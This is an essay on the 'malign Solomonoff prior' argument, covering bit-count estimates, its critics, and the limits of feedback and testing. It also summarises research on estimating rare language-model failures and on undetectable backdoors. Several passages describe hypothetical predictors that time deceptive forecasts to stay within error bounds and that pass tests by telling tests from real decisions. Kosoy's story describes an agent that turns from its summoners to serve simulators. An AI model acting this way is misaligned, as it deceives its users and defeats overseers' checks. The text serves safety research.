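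Xu estimates the length of a program with inhabitants using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The rule takes about 4 bytes, a starting pattern inside an eight-by-eight square takes 8, and an instruction to read a certain cell at certain intervals takes 2. Xu rounds the total to 16 bytes and gives a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. The size of the starting pattern is a guess, because nobody has shown that any pattern this small leads to intelligent life. It is known only that a pattern of ten cells can grow forever and that one of twelve can copy itself in a related game.

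But the premise doesn't depend on that guess. If our universe follows simple laws from a simple beginning, at least one fairly short program contains agents. Even critics of the argument usually accept this.

### Motive and cost

Christiano illustrates the motive with a story about our distant descendants. They discover that a very small Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, reproduces all of physics. They infer that their universe has a high weight in some civilisation's version of the prior, and that whatever a program reads from their universe affects that civilisation's forecasts. They use a tiny fraction of their resources to influence those forecasts, hoping to promote what they value in a universe they could never visit.

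Xu gives a small example of how this could work. The prior includes a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, outputs 1 in every hour when a cubic metre of iron is on the Moon and 0 otherwise. We could make this program output anything we liked by moving iron. The program is too long to have much weight, but agents could look for simpler rules of this kind and concentrate on those. They might gain most by influencing forecasts about which computer program a user should run next, because they could then get their own design built.

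Working out who uses the prior, and for what, would take a great deal of computation that the agents could use in their own universe. Xu replies that the amount needed is roughly fixed while the number of possible targets is large, and that some universes have far more computing power than others. The agents can also reduce the expected computation by deciding at random whether to make the attempt. If they go ahead with a probability of one per cent, they use 99 per cent less computation on average, and the weight of their hypothesis falls by a factor of 100, or just under 7 bits. A hypothesis that would have outweighed the honest one by a thousand to one still outweighs it by ten to one.

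Agents in different universes would want different things, but their efforts may not cancel out. Weight falls exponentially with program length, so one simple universe may outweigh all its rivals. Few of the agents may care about a given decision. A hundred civilisations with equal weight could also each act with a probability of one per cent, or bargain with one another, although it's unclear how they would do this without contact.

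A more basic difficulty is that nobody runs all the programs in the prior. At most, a user reasons about what they would output, so the agents' choices make a difference only if that reasoning tracks them. Christiano accepts that this matters, and expects it to be many people's main disagreement with him. If few agents see a reason to act on such a connection, their joint weight falls. If none do, the argument fails, even if every bit count favours it.

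### What it costs to point to a camera

Suppose the user's data come from a camera. The honest hypothesis has to specify the laws and starting conditions of our universe, and where in it to find the data. Locating one cubic metre in the observable universe takes about 268 bits, and locating one second since the Big Bang takes another 59. The hypothesis also needs a rule that turns the state of the camera's electronics into a string of symbols.

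A malign hypothesis also needs a universe and a reading rule, but its rule can point to something the agents built to be easy for a short program to find, whereas nobody designed the camera that way. The agents could write their message in the highest-energy events in their universe, in star-sized clumps of matter, in the most common pattern, or in all of these at once. The agents also find our camera by their own search, so the program doesn't have to contain its location.

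The following numbers are invented to show how the comparison works. A chance of one in 2^k reduces a hypothesis's weight by the same factor as k extra bits of program, so it can be added to the program length as k bits.

| Item | Honest hypothesis | Malign hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 500 bits | 500 bits |
| Rule for reading the data | 400 bits | 200 bits |
| One civilisation in a thousand makes the attempt | – | 10 bits |
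| It picks this camera out of a trillion targets | – | 40 bits |
| Total | 900 bits | 750 bits |

The malign hypothesis is 150 bits shorter than the true one, so its weight is 2¹⁵⁰ times as large. This ratio stays the same as long as both predict the camera's data perfectly, and the mixture's forecasts are in effect the agents' forecasts. When the agents lie, the mixture gives the truth a probability of about 2⁻¹⁵⁰ and has a log loss of about 150 bits. The classical guarantee permits a loss of up to 900 bits in this environment, so the theorem and the malign-prior argument are compatible.

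If the agents' reading rule took 400 bits instead of 200, the malign total would be 950 bits. The honest hypothesis would then outweigh the malign one by a factor of 2⁵⁰, and the agents' influence would be negligible. The conclusion depends on differences between quantities that nobody can calculate and that change with the choice of universal machine.

The agents can gain an advantage by concentrating on users whose machines make the agents' universe simple to describe. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable machine, which would give the agents 20 to 30 bits. If only one decision in a thousand is important, ignoring the rest gives them another 10 bits. A user could try to prevent this by choosing the machine according to some precise detail of history that would take a lot of computation to simulate, though it might take little computation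 in some universes.

Xu also argues that the observations that identify an important decision would contain at least a million bytes, far more than a universe of 10 to 1,000 bytes. This comparison is less convincing, because a megabyte of observations doesn't require a megabyte of program, and the honest hypothesis compresses the same observations. The relevant quantity is the difference in length between the malign programs and the honest one.

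One critic suggested that if a string is important to predict, it must be important for a simple reason, which should provide a short honest program for it. Christiano answered that a camera on a decision-making robot is more important than other places on Earth but no simpler to describe. If one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing, agents who look only for those strings save about 50 bits over a description that treats all strings alike.

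### Can the agents reach the output?

Michael Cohen denies that malign hypotheses make up most of the prior. He models each program as a machine that runs a universe on its work tapes and has a separate output tape, which it can write to but never reads. Nothing on the output tape affects the universe, so its inhabitants could learn all of their physics without observing the output. For every machine that writes a 1 in some circumstance, there is another with equal weight that writes a 0. Cohen concludes that agents who build a beacon are only assuming that what stands out in their world also matters to the output.

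Christiano replies that the same ignorance is an equal disadvantage for the honest hypothesis, since its reading rule also has to be the right one out of many. The agents don't need to know which machine they are in, because they live in many machines that differ only in their output rules, and only some of those machines need to output the intended string. A machine that reads the beacon wrongly outputs garbage, and the user's data soon eliminate it. He thinks the camera has two small advantages, since it appears earlier in history and in a world with fewer conspicuous things.

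Cohen later conceded that the agents are not completely ignorant. If they write down a particular thousand-bit string, that string becomes somewhat more likely to appear in the output. He still thought this gave them very little control.

His other objection seems stronger because it accepts that the agents have their beacon and proposes a competitor, a short program. This program might go through possible worlds directly, find the data streams that important decisions depend on, and output them in proportion to their weight. By ignoring unimportant data, it would save the same bits as the agents do. But it contains no agents planning to deceive anyone, so it never switches to predictions meant to harm the user.

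Cohen roughly estimated 96 bits for the agents and 30 for the direct program, which would therefore outweigh the agents by 2⁶⁶ to one. The 96 bits include 18 for the agents' evolution, 18 for a machine that hasn't started its output before they act, 40 for a correct guess about an output they can control, 15 for the decision to reproduce important data, and 5 for the decision to deceive. During the discussion he lowered the 40 to 25, which still leaves a difference of 51 bits. These are personal estimates with wide margins, and his original 50 per cent range for the correct guess alone was 18 to 150 bits.

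Christiano answered that if a short program can search worlds for important predictions, a similar and probably simpler program can search them for signals that a civilisation made to be found. Cohen's first impression was that the two searches differ by no more than 8 to 15 bits. Christiano also pointed out that 15 and 5 bits together mean only one civilisation in a million tries to deceive users, which he found surprisingly low but not indefensible.

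Both had to estimate the numbers by judgement. But Cohen's direct program makes the argument harder to establish, because malign hypotheses now have to outweigh every harmless short program that favours important data, as well as the literal simulation with coordinates for a camera.

### Why Wyeth partly changed his mind

Cole Wyeth used to reject the malign prior argument. He thought the prior was correct to give serious weight to the possibility of being in a simulation, and that we should do the same, so there was no attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains why he now takes the argument more seriously. He imagines someone using the prior in a universe he calls Predictoria. A civilisation in another simple universe, Adversaria, simulates Predictoria and interferes at important moments.

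Wyeth quotes a bit count from Wei Dai's reply to Wyeth's earlier rebuttal. Suppose both universes have the same laws but different starting conditions, and Adversaria builds a trillion copies of Predictoria. The program for the real Predictoria consists of the laws, Predictoria's starting conditions and a pointer to the planet. The program for a copy has the same laws, but uses Adversaria's starting conditions and a pointer to that copy. If these programs are about equally long, the copies together outweigh the original by a trillion to one, or 40 bits. Dai adds the condition that civilisations like Adversaria's are not much rarer than those like Predictoria's.

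Wyeth had objected that Adversaria saves no bits, because it also has to specify which planet to simulate. He changed his mind because the Solomonoff prior doesn't assume that a predictor is a physical thing running on a computer. Before any data arrive, the observations could just as well come from the inside of a star or from a dust cloud. The honest hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to place the sensors on a robot or a brain. Adversaria only wants to influence decision-makers, so it ignores stars and dust clouds without extra instructions, and most of the pointer needs no extra bits.

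A person wouldn't be surprised to be part of the universe, since anything that reasons about our universe is part of it. The prior assigns this a low probability, and Wyeth thinks this seemingly inappropriate assignment could give Adversaria an opening. He doesn't know whether Adversaria would save more description length this way than its physics would add. He concludes only that the argument has no obvious logical flaw.

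### Agents that cannot compute the prior

The blogger nostalgebraist objects that the agents live in computable universes, so they can't calculate the Solomonoff prior or simulate a user who does. They can simulate only users who rely on a computable substitute, and a practical substitute would favour programs that run quickly. The agents' own program is extremely slow, because it has to simulate a universe until life evolves there and then simulate other universes, so it has almost no weight in a practical substitute. The agents can still influence the true prior, but they can't foresee how anyone will use it.

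Self-reference is another problem. If the user's predictor runs the agents' program, then a simulation of the user contains a simulation of the agents. That inner simulation runs more slowly than the agents' real history, because the computer also has to simulate irrelevant galaxies and other programs. By the time it reaches the moment when the predictor reads the agents' output, the real agents have long since produced that output and can no longer change it.

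A defender of the argument replied that influence doesn't require a full simulation. An expert who is one of a government's ten advisers can guess which signals the government will trust, and exploit them, without simulating the whole government. But nostalgebraist argues that someone has to show that such a shortcut exists here. The agents must understand the predictor well enough to steer it with less computing power than it has, and the usual presentations of the argument contain no explanation of how they could.

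The same defender argued that theorists often study an ideal case and correct for the differences later. According to nostalgebraist, that works only if small departures from the ideal have small effects. For example, a fluid with even a little viscosity has a boundary layer, a thin region of slowed fluid next to a solid surface, which a fluid with no viscosity lacks. Engineers can't predict the forces on a wing without accounting for this layer. If computability is a difference of this kind, then we can learn little about agents who can't compute the prior by studying agents who could.

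Readers of Wyeth's post discussed a computable substitute that gives equal weight to all programs up to a fixed length and running time. Its total error is bounded, like the Solomonoff prior's, but only relative to programs within the same limits. One reader considered this good enough. Another replied that a full simulation of our universe would exceed any realistic time limit, so the best program might be a compact general-purpose predictor with goals of its own. It could wait as long as it chose before making a false forecast, and a bound on total error would not prevent this.

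The uncomputability objection is therefore strongest against Christiano's original scenario, in which agents study users of the exact prior. It is weaker when people use approximations, because the hypotheses might then include fast programs with goals, though nobody has shown that they would.

### Waiting for the decisive moment

Xu argues that a program can predict correctly for a million steps and then give false predictions without an extra instruction that says when to switch. Such an instruction would always make the program longer than the same program without it. The program Xu describes contains only the laws and starting conditions of a universe and a reading rule. The universe's inhabitants decide to predict well and then to lie, as a means to their ends.

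Specifying when the agents lie can still reduce a hypothesis's weight. If they are equally likely to lie at any of a thousand moments, the hypothesis that they lie at a particular one has 10 bits less weight. Wyeth uses a related counting argument. Fewer than 2^k programs are shorter than k bits, so only a few moments in a long history can have short descriptions. Simple candidates for an intervention therefore become rarer as time passes. Hypotheses that predict an intervention also lose weight when none occurs, so Predictoria should eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation of this kind. But this could take many years, and the risk would remain highest around important decisions. Dai suggests that Adversaria could also maintain the number of copies that have seen no intervention by stopping each copy after interfering with it and starting a new one from an untouched copy.

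Cohen doubts that the agents would ever choose to lie. If they believe that someone runs their universe only because its output keeps matching real data, they would expect a deliberate error to end their existence, and most of them would vote against it. Christiano thinks this misunderstands the prior, which assigns weight to all programs whether or not anyone runs them, so a wrong output would not end anyone's existence. Cohen's estimate of 5 bits for the decision to deceive reflects this disagreement, since it means that 31 out of 32 civilisations that try to control their output do so to survive.

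A record of correct predictions before the decisive moment is no more evidence against the agents than it was against the punishing environment in the dogmatic prior.

Wyeth still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice, because the argument depends on many assumptions about both universes. Adversaria has to be simple, and intelligent life has to evolve there fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time may be long. That life has to care a great deal about influencing other universes, have a lot of computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rivals it can't easily reason about. Predictoria has to be computable and preferably simple, and its predictor has to be able to reason about Adversaria. Even if all this holds, Wyeth thinks Adversaria would not greatly outweigh the alternatives and would lose weight over time.

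Xu treats the argument as closer to an existence claim, which needs only one suitable universe. That is a fair answer to the objection that most universes would fail Wyeth's tests. But that universe must also outweigh the honest hypothesis and Cohen's direct program, and its existence doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Is the forecast an error?

Even if the agents get the prior to predict what they want, the prediction may not be wrong, because if most beings with the user's observations live in simulations, the user should expect to be in one too.

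*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) holds that Christiano's argument depends little on Solomonoff induction and that a more general argument can replace it. The following example makes the argument without using program lengths. A government asks its oracle, a system that only answers questions, what will happen if it switches on a new machine. Somewhere else, a civilisation that would benefit from the machine has made 999 simulated copies of this situation and arranged for the machine to bring prosperity in every copy. In the one unsimulated world, the machine brings ruin. All 1,000 oracles have the same evidence, so each forecasts prosperity with a probability of 99.9 per cent.

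That forecast is well calibrated, since 999 of the 1,000 oracles will see prosperity, and better reasoning from the same evidence would not improve it. But the unsimulated government switches on the machine and is ruined. This error is adversarially selected because the simulators chose where it would occur.

An oracle that doesn't use the Solomonoff prior still needs some prior. It has to estimate how many civilisations run such simulations and justify counting each copy equally. A sceptic who rejects Christiano's bit counts can reject these judgements too. But the general argument shows that replacing the Solomonoff prior may not avoid the problem.

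Vanessa Kosoy reaches a similar conclusion in a review below Xu's post. In her story, seven wizards summon a being without memories to save their world. The being wonders why it is the one summoned rather than someone else. It works out that many simple universes contain civilisations that would simulate exactly its point of view, concludes that the simulators are its true summoners, and sets out to serve them instead of the wizards.

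Kosoy thinks this can happen to any agent that favours simple explanations, can reason well enough about which civilisations exist in simple universes, and has hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations. Such hypotheses need rules that link a universe to what one agent in it perceives, and malign hypotheses can use shorter ones. She thinks a penalty for slow programs would not remove the danger, and that neural networks could face it too. She expects any robust defence to require hypotheses that don't start from the agent's own viewpoint. Her review is informal and leaves the formal analysis for later.

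Another reader thought that humans don't reason this way. He said no argument about distant universes would persuade him to stab his family, and he suggested building a system that stops and asks for help whenever its motives conflict. Kosoy replied that people do cut each other open in surgery, and that some do terrible things because they expect heaven or hell. Kosoy also argued that a system that stopped at every slight conflict would never act, while one that tolerated slight conflicts would follow the malign hypotheses because it would consider them astronomically more probable. The reader still doubted he could ever be more than 95 per cent confident in an argument of this kind.

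### Weighting hypotheses by what is at stake

The government in the oracle example could avoid ruin without changing its beliefs about simulations. Suppose the simulators switch off each copy soon after the decision, so that prosperity there is worth only 1 unit, while ruin in the unsimulated world costs a million. The expected value of switching on the machine is then

0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 1,000,000 ≈ −999,

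and the government should leave it off. It goes wrong only if it reads "prosperity, 99.9 per cent" and assumes that the stakes are the same in every case.

One proposal is therefore to multiply each hypothesis's weight by how much the user's choice matters if that hypothesis is true, and to forecast with the new weights. In the example, the simulated copies get a combined weight of 999 and the unsimulated world gets 1,000,000, so the adjusted probability of ruin is 99.9 per cent. This is a forecast for the cases in which the decision has large consequences, not a belief about what the user will see.

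However, the user needs to know the stakes under each hypothesis, and that estimate comes from the same prior. If the malign hypotheses include a vast reward or punishment for the simulated government, they can raise the simulated stakes to a million as well, and the adjusted forecast returns to 99.9 per cent prosperity. Capping the stakes would limit this but would also make the user underrate real consequences above the cap.

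An oracle's answer may not contain enough information to make the adjustment. From a single forecast of 99.9 per cent, the government can't tell how much of the probability comes from simulations. It needs the forecast under each hypothesis, which a predictor can't supply if it doesn't represent its hypotheses separately. If a system is still learning what its users value, and learns this from the prior's forecasts, the simulators may also be able to influence what it counts as important.

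A reader of Wyeth's post suggested a policy of refusing to do what simulators want. Simulators have a reason to simulate only users who would respond, so a user known never to respond is not worth simulating. Another reader answered that malign hypotheses aren't identified as malign. The planner sees only that its model of the world has started to forecast terrible outcomes for most of the available actions. To disregard those forecasts, it would first have to believe that someone is manipulating them, and that belief would have to come from the same prior.

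## Do feedback and testing remove badly placed errors?

A user who can't tell which hypotheses are manipulating a forecast might wait for them to be wrong, because Bayesian updating lowers the weight of any hypothesis that predicts wrongly, whether or not the error is deliberate. How far this protects a planner depends on how much weight a hypothesis loses for an error and on when the planner learns the outcome.

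### What one false forecast costs

Suppose that malign hypotheses, perhaps because they have shorter programs, together have 1,000 times the weight of the honest one. All of them have predicted perfectly so far. At one forecast, the honest hypothesis gives the actual outcome a probability of 1 and the malign ones give it 0.001. The mixture gives it

(1 × 1 + 1,000 × 0.001) / 1,001 ≈ 0.002.

When the outcome arrives, updating leaves the honest hypothesis with a weight of 1 and cuts the malign ones from 1,000 to 1, so the two are level. If the malign hypotheses make the same error again, the mixture assigns the truth a probability of about 0.5, and the next update leaves them with a thousandth of the honest hypothesis's weight. A third such error would hardly change the mixture's forecast.

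The mixture's excess log loss against the honest hypothesis cannot exceed log₂ 1,001, about 10 bits. The first false forecast adds 9 of those bits, and the second adds the last one. So the malign hypotheses can cause very few observed errors, but one may be enough to cause harm if it concerns a critical decision.

A larger advantage in weight allows more errors. In the previous section's invented bit count, the malign hypothesis was 150 bits ahead, so it could make 15 errors of this size before the honest hypothesis caught up. Malign hypotheses also lose much less weight from smaller distortions. If an event has a true chance of 50 per cent and they forecast 60 per cent, they lose only about 0.03 bits each time on average, so an advantage of 1,000 to one would last for about 340 such forecasts. Such a distortion could change a planner's choice between two nearly equal options, though it shifts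 the expected value by only a tenth of what is at stake.

The danger also requires most of the malign weight to favour the same false forecast at the same time. If 1,000 malign hypotheses each have the same weight as the honest one but make their single false forecasts at different moments, at least 1,000 of the 1,001 hypotheses are right at any given moment. The mixture then gives the truth a probability of at least 0.999.

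### Outcomes that arrive late or never

None of this happens until the outcome enters the data. Suppose a government asks which of two sites for nuclear waste will still be sealed in ten thousand years. The malign hypotheses assign the true answer a probability of 0.001 and the mixture assigns it 0.002, so the government picks the wrong site. Nobody in the government will observe the outcome, so the weights stay at 1,000 to one, and the malign hypotheses can cause the same error on the next question of this kind. Off-path forecasts also go uncorrected, because the planner never takes the actions that would test them.

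Delay is a less absolute problem but can do just as much harm. If a user makes one decision a day and learns each outcome 100 days later, the malign hypotheses can assign the true outcome a probability of 0.001 in 100 forecasts before the first outcome arrives. The mixture makes all 100 forecasts with its old weights, so it gives the true outcome 0.002 each time, and its total excess is about 900 bits. The ceiling of 10 bits doesn't apply, because the theorem assumes that each outcome arrives before the next forecast. The first two outcomes remove nearly all of the malign hypotheses' weight, but by then the user has already made 100 bad decisions.

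Prompt feedback does not help if the decision leads into a trap, a state from which there is no recovery. If the ferry sinks, its captain learns at once that the forecast was wrong, and the mixture's next forecast will be better, but the improvement comes too late to save the ferry.

One critic of the malign-prior argument relied on the large-data guarantee, under which the Solomonoff prior, given enough data, predicts as well as the best program in any computable world. The critic concluded that malign agents can't keep their influence anywhere except in worlds that react to the predictor's output, where the guarantee fails. Christiano answered that the danger requires only that the user faces important decisions without being able to get feedback on them, and that the prior contains malign agents who can recognise those decisions. Such agents can keep their weight by forecasting honestly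 everywhere else.

He also conceded that it isn't important whether the prior is malign if the user gets feedback on every important decision and then has time to recover from a catastrophe. He thinks the problem is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. In his view, it comes from being far weaker than the agents inside one's own prior, a situation we should avoid for other reasons.

The condition about recognising decisions suggests a partial defence. Suppose an inspector investigates one decision in ten, chosen at random after the forecast, and the malign hypotheses can't predict which. On average, the inspector would first catch them on their tenth false forecast. That is good protection when each decision is small, but a single decisive forecast would still have a 90 per cent chance of escaping inspection, and an inspection after the decision had been carried out might come too late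 to undo the harm.

The critic liked the emphasis on feedback but thought catastrophes were irrelevant. The critic argued that feedback could come from training before anyone relies on the system, as long as the trainers can tell right decisions from wrong ones in every class of problem that a hypothesis could detect. Christiano replied that the trainers also have to find the relevant problems. They can search for them in advance, or learn from them as they arise if no single mistake is catastrophic. If they can do neither, the first such problem may cause a catastrophe even though anyone could have identified the right decision.

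### Low-stakes settings

In *low stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano describes a setting in which learning from mistakes is good enough. He calls stakes low when no small number of decisions matters much, so what matters is the system's average behavior over periods far longer than it takes to collect data and retrain. This requires, among other things, that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources.

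The formal version uses two quantities. Let ρ be the most that expected utility can differ between two choices at one step, assuming that the system behaves as its users want from then on. Let k be the delay, so that a system deciding at step t + k has learned from everything up to step t. Over T decisions, the goal is for total utility to fall short of a well-behaved system's by at most a constant times

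ρ · k · √T.

If the constant is 1 throughout, then with ρ at 1 and k at 10, the permitted shortfall over 10,000 decisions is 1,000 units, or a tenth of a unit per decision. Over a million decisions it is 10,000 units, or a hundredth of a unit per decision. But for the bank with a million farms, the single large loan makes ρ a million, which takes the bank out of the low-stakes setting. Even with a delay of one step, the permitted shortfall is then a billion units, although the bank lent only about two million in total.

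The goal has not been proved for trained neural networks. Christiano notes that the usual proof works only for convex problems, roughly those in which gradual improvement can't get stuck, though he gives informal reasons to expect something similar for networks. The argument also needs feedback to be accurate as well as prompt. It assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision was, which he concedes nobody can calculate, since the best decision may depend on facts that we learn only years later. He also warns that small decisions can add up, so a world where every big change takes thousands of tiny steps could still go badly wrong if people can't understand the steps.

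### Does a bound on total error exclude hostile predictors?

Two readers of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* disagreed about this when discussing the computable mixture mentioned earlier, which limits the length and running time of its programs. One asked how anyone could know that the program dominating this mixture would have no goals of its own. The other replied that the error bounds settle the question.

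Those bounds cover the total expected error over all the data. The sceptic first thought they held only on average or in the long run, and the defender corrected this. The sceptic then said that a hostile predictor could stay well below the bounds by carefully timing its few false forecasts, or by making them only about actions that nobody is likely to take.

The sceptic is right that a predictor can stay within the bound and still deceive the user. In the calculation with 1,000 times the honest weight, the bound was 10 bits and the decisive false forecast used 9 of them. A total bound does rule out a predictor that keeps making false forecasts whose outcomes the user promptly sees. The defender's position is therefore reasonable for low-stakes decisions, but it fails when one decision matters more than all the others.

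In another exchange under the same post, readers considered simulators who promise rewards to a user. One participant said that the user would learn the truth when the rewards failed to arrive. Threats might stay credible for longer, because a user who always obeys never learns whether the simulators would have carried them out. Another participant replied that the user may also discover a broken promise too late, after doing something irreversible to earn the reward, such as handing over all power.

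### What a clean test record establishes

Testing gives feedback before the stakes are high. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A tester who sees no failure in n trials can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This limit is one in a thousand after 3,000 trials without a failure, and one in a million after three million.

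Even that may not be low enough for a system in wide use. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that if each answer has a one in a million chance of being harmful, a system that answers a million queries a day will produce one harmful answer a day on average.

The more serious limitation is that the 3/n figure applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the trials. In the example of the machine with 20 switches, the predictor overrates one setting out of 1,048,576, and the planner chooses that setting every time. A tester who tried 3,000 random settings would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. Even then, a single win or loss couldn't show whether the setting wins a quarter of the time or three quarters.

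If the planner reaches each situation at most κ times as often as the tests did, where κ is the coverage ratio, its failure rate is at most κ times the tested rate. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the tested rate is below about 0.001 with 95% confidence. If κ is 1,000, the limit on the planner's failure rate is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so the tests put no useful limit on it. An opponent who looks for weaknesses can raise κ as far as the rules allow. A malign hypothesis that can distinguish tests from real decisions would pass every test.

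The tester can avoid the problem by letting the planner choose its own plans in the situations it will really face, and then carrying them out, which makes κ equal to 1. The experimenters found the faulty model in the Wall task this way, but they could reset the simulator after each failure. When a plan might lead into a trap, carrying it out may cause the disaster that the test was supposed to prevent. Running the plan in a simulator is safe, but the simulator then has to be accurate in the same situations where the planner's model may be wrong.

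### Estimating rare failures

Recent work on rare failures mostly concerns language models, which predict the next word and write by drawing words from those predictions. Angell and colleagues gave five small, safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When it drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests received at least one harmful answer. An automated judge scored the answers, so some of the increase could come from the judge's own rare mistakes, which also add up over 10,000 answers.

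Drawing 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, and importance sampling needs fewer. The tester alters the model so that failures become common, samples from the altered version, and weights each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, if the altered version makes every failing text 100,000 times as likely, each failure counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. A hundred failures in 1,000 samples then give an estimated failure rate of one in a million, which would take millions of ordinary samples to obtain.

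Angell and colleagues alter a model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. They match the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and need about 500 samples for probabilities of around one in 10,000. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead train the model to change its weights, and estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. For words that GPT-2 Small produces in fewer than one in ten million short texts, they needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true probability 95 per cent of the time. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even including training, their method used about 950 times less computation.

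Those figures come from a favourable case, in which the "failure" was the appearance of one chosen word. Yang and colleagues used this test because the word's true probability can be worked out independently. When they required three words in any order, the largest efficiency gain was 11-fold, and for the more common combinations their method was less efficient than ordinary sampling.

The method can also miss an entire route to failure. Suppose a system can fail by one route with a probability of one in a billion and by another with a probability of one in a million. If the altered model makes only the rarer route common, a few thousand samples will give a total failure probability of about one in a billion, which is a thousand times too low. Yang and colleagues warn that the usual check, which looks at how evenly the correction weights are spread, can still give a good result in such a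 case. This is a serious gap for adversarially selected errors, because an adversary would use the route that the tester didn't think of.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies failures that depend on a rare input rather than on a rare draw. When the probability of failure is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, methods that search through inputs often find no trigger and return an estimate of exactly zero. The paper's method instead searches the model's internal activations through a series of easier thresholds. A one in a billion chance, for example, can be split into nine steps that each have a one in ten chance. This method doesn't need to find an actual input, but it relies on a fitted description of normal activations, and any mismatch between that description and the real activations biases the result. In experiments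 with very small models, the best method depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized. If missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, a method that tends to overestimate can be preferable to a more accurate one.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need an altered model. The method repeatedly shifts the sampling budget towards unfinished texts that look more likely to end in failure, based on the model's internal state.

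Another approach extrapolates from the worst cases seen so far. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each query was to produce a given harmful output. They fitted a line to the ten most dangerous queries, on a suitable logarithmic scale, and extended it to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from a sample of 900. In all, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten. But they assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the earlier ones, and that nobody adapts to the model's defences. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so the first assumption may fail even when nobody is trying to cause harm.

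### Searching for failures on purpose

A tester can also act as the opponent and look directly for the worst case. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argued for this in reinforcement learning, on the grounds that standard tests are very inefficient at finding rare catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety. Yang and colleagues observe that finding an input that causes a failure doesn't show how often the failure will occur. But if a planner or an opponent will search anyway, the failure's existence may matter more than its frequency.

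When a search finds a failure, developers can train the model on it. Finding none doesn't prove that none exist, because a stronger or different search might succeed. The defended Go programs, for example, lost to newly trained attackers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can even plant errors that no efficient tester could find by querying the model. The theorem assumes that someone hides the errors deliberately, so it gives no reason to expect ordinary training to produce errors that are equally hard to find.

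## Is there a kind of forecast accuracy that does justify acting on forecasts?

Neither log loss nor a clean test record depends on what the user will do with a forecast. Another group of researchers starts from the user's decision and looks for standards that would let people act on forecasts as if they were true, even if the forecaster knows nothing about those people's aims.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as forecast. For example, it should rain on 60 per cent of the days given a 60 per cent chance of rain. The usual measure of miscalibration is the distance between each forecast probability and how often it rained on the days given that forecast, averaged over all the days.

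A calibrated forecaster can be useless for a particular decision. The ferry captain's weather service made forecasts for 3,650 days, and a storm came on one of them. If the service had put the risk of a storm at one in 3,650 every evening, it would have been perfectly calibrated. But a captain who accepts any risk below one in 1,000 would have sailed every day, including the day of the storm.

Calibration does protect users from a mistake that a good score allows. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, give an example that we can restate for 100 days, half of them rainy. A forecaster forecasts either 0 or 100 per cent chance of rain each morning and is right on 40 rainy days and 40 dry ones. The average squared error is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 per cent. Each day, a user can bet on rain, to win 0.9 units or lose 0.1, or on a dry day, to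 win 0.1 or lose 0.9. By trusting the forecasts, the user wins a net 30 units. If the forecast had been 50 per cent every day, the user would have bet on rain each time and won a net 40.

It actually rained 20 per cent of the time after one of the forecaster's two forecasts and 80 per cent of the time after the other. If the forecaster had given those figures instead, the user would also have bet on rain every day, because the bet is worth taking whenever the chance of rain is above 10 per cent. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a general limit on the loss from trusting forecasts. If payoffs are between −1 and 1, a user who trusts the forecasts falls behind one who knows only the overall frequency of rain by at most four times the calibration error per day.

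### Decision calibration

Full calibration is expensive when there are many possible outcomes, because the number of distinct forecasts can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes, and each forecast needs its own data. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, define a cheaper standard for a stated class of losses and decision rules. Let p̂(X) be the forecast for a case X, ℓ a loss function, and δ a rule that turns a forecast into an action. The forecasts are decision calibrated if, for every loss and rule in the class,

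E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂(X)))],

where Ŷ is an outcome drawn from the forecast and Y is the real outcome. The left-hand side is the average loss that a user would calculate from the forecasts, and the right-hand side is the average loss that the user actually incurs. Users therefore know their average loss in advance. They also do at least as well by minimising the forecast loss as they would by following a rule designed for any other loss in the class.

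This standard is easier to meet because a user choosing among K actions needs the forecasts to be right only on average within each group of cases that lead to the same action. Zhao and colleagues use an algorithm that looks for the grouping in which the forecasts are most wrong, shifts the forecasts in each group by their average error, and repeats. The amount of data it needs grows only polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes. They tested it on images of skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses, where a hospital had to decide whether to treat. Before the correction, the hospital's true loss was generally much greater than the forecasts implied. Afterwards the true loss almost matched the forecast loss, although it fell only slightly in tests with many randomly chosen loss functions.

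*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that acting on forecasts as if they were true gives the best worst-case average payoff when all you know about them is that they pass the decision-calibration tests for your problem.

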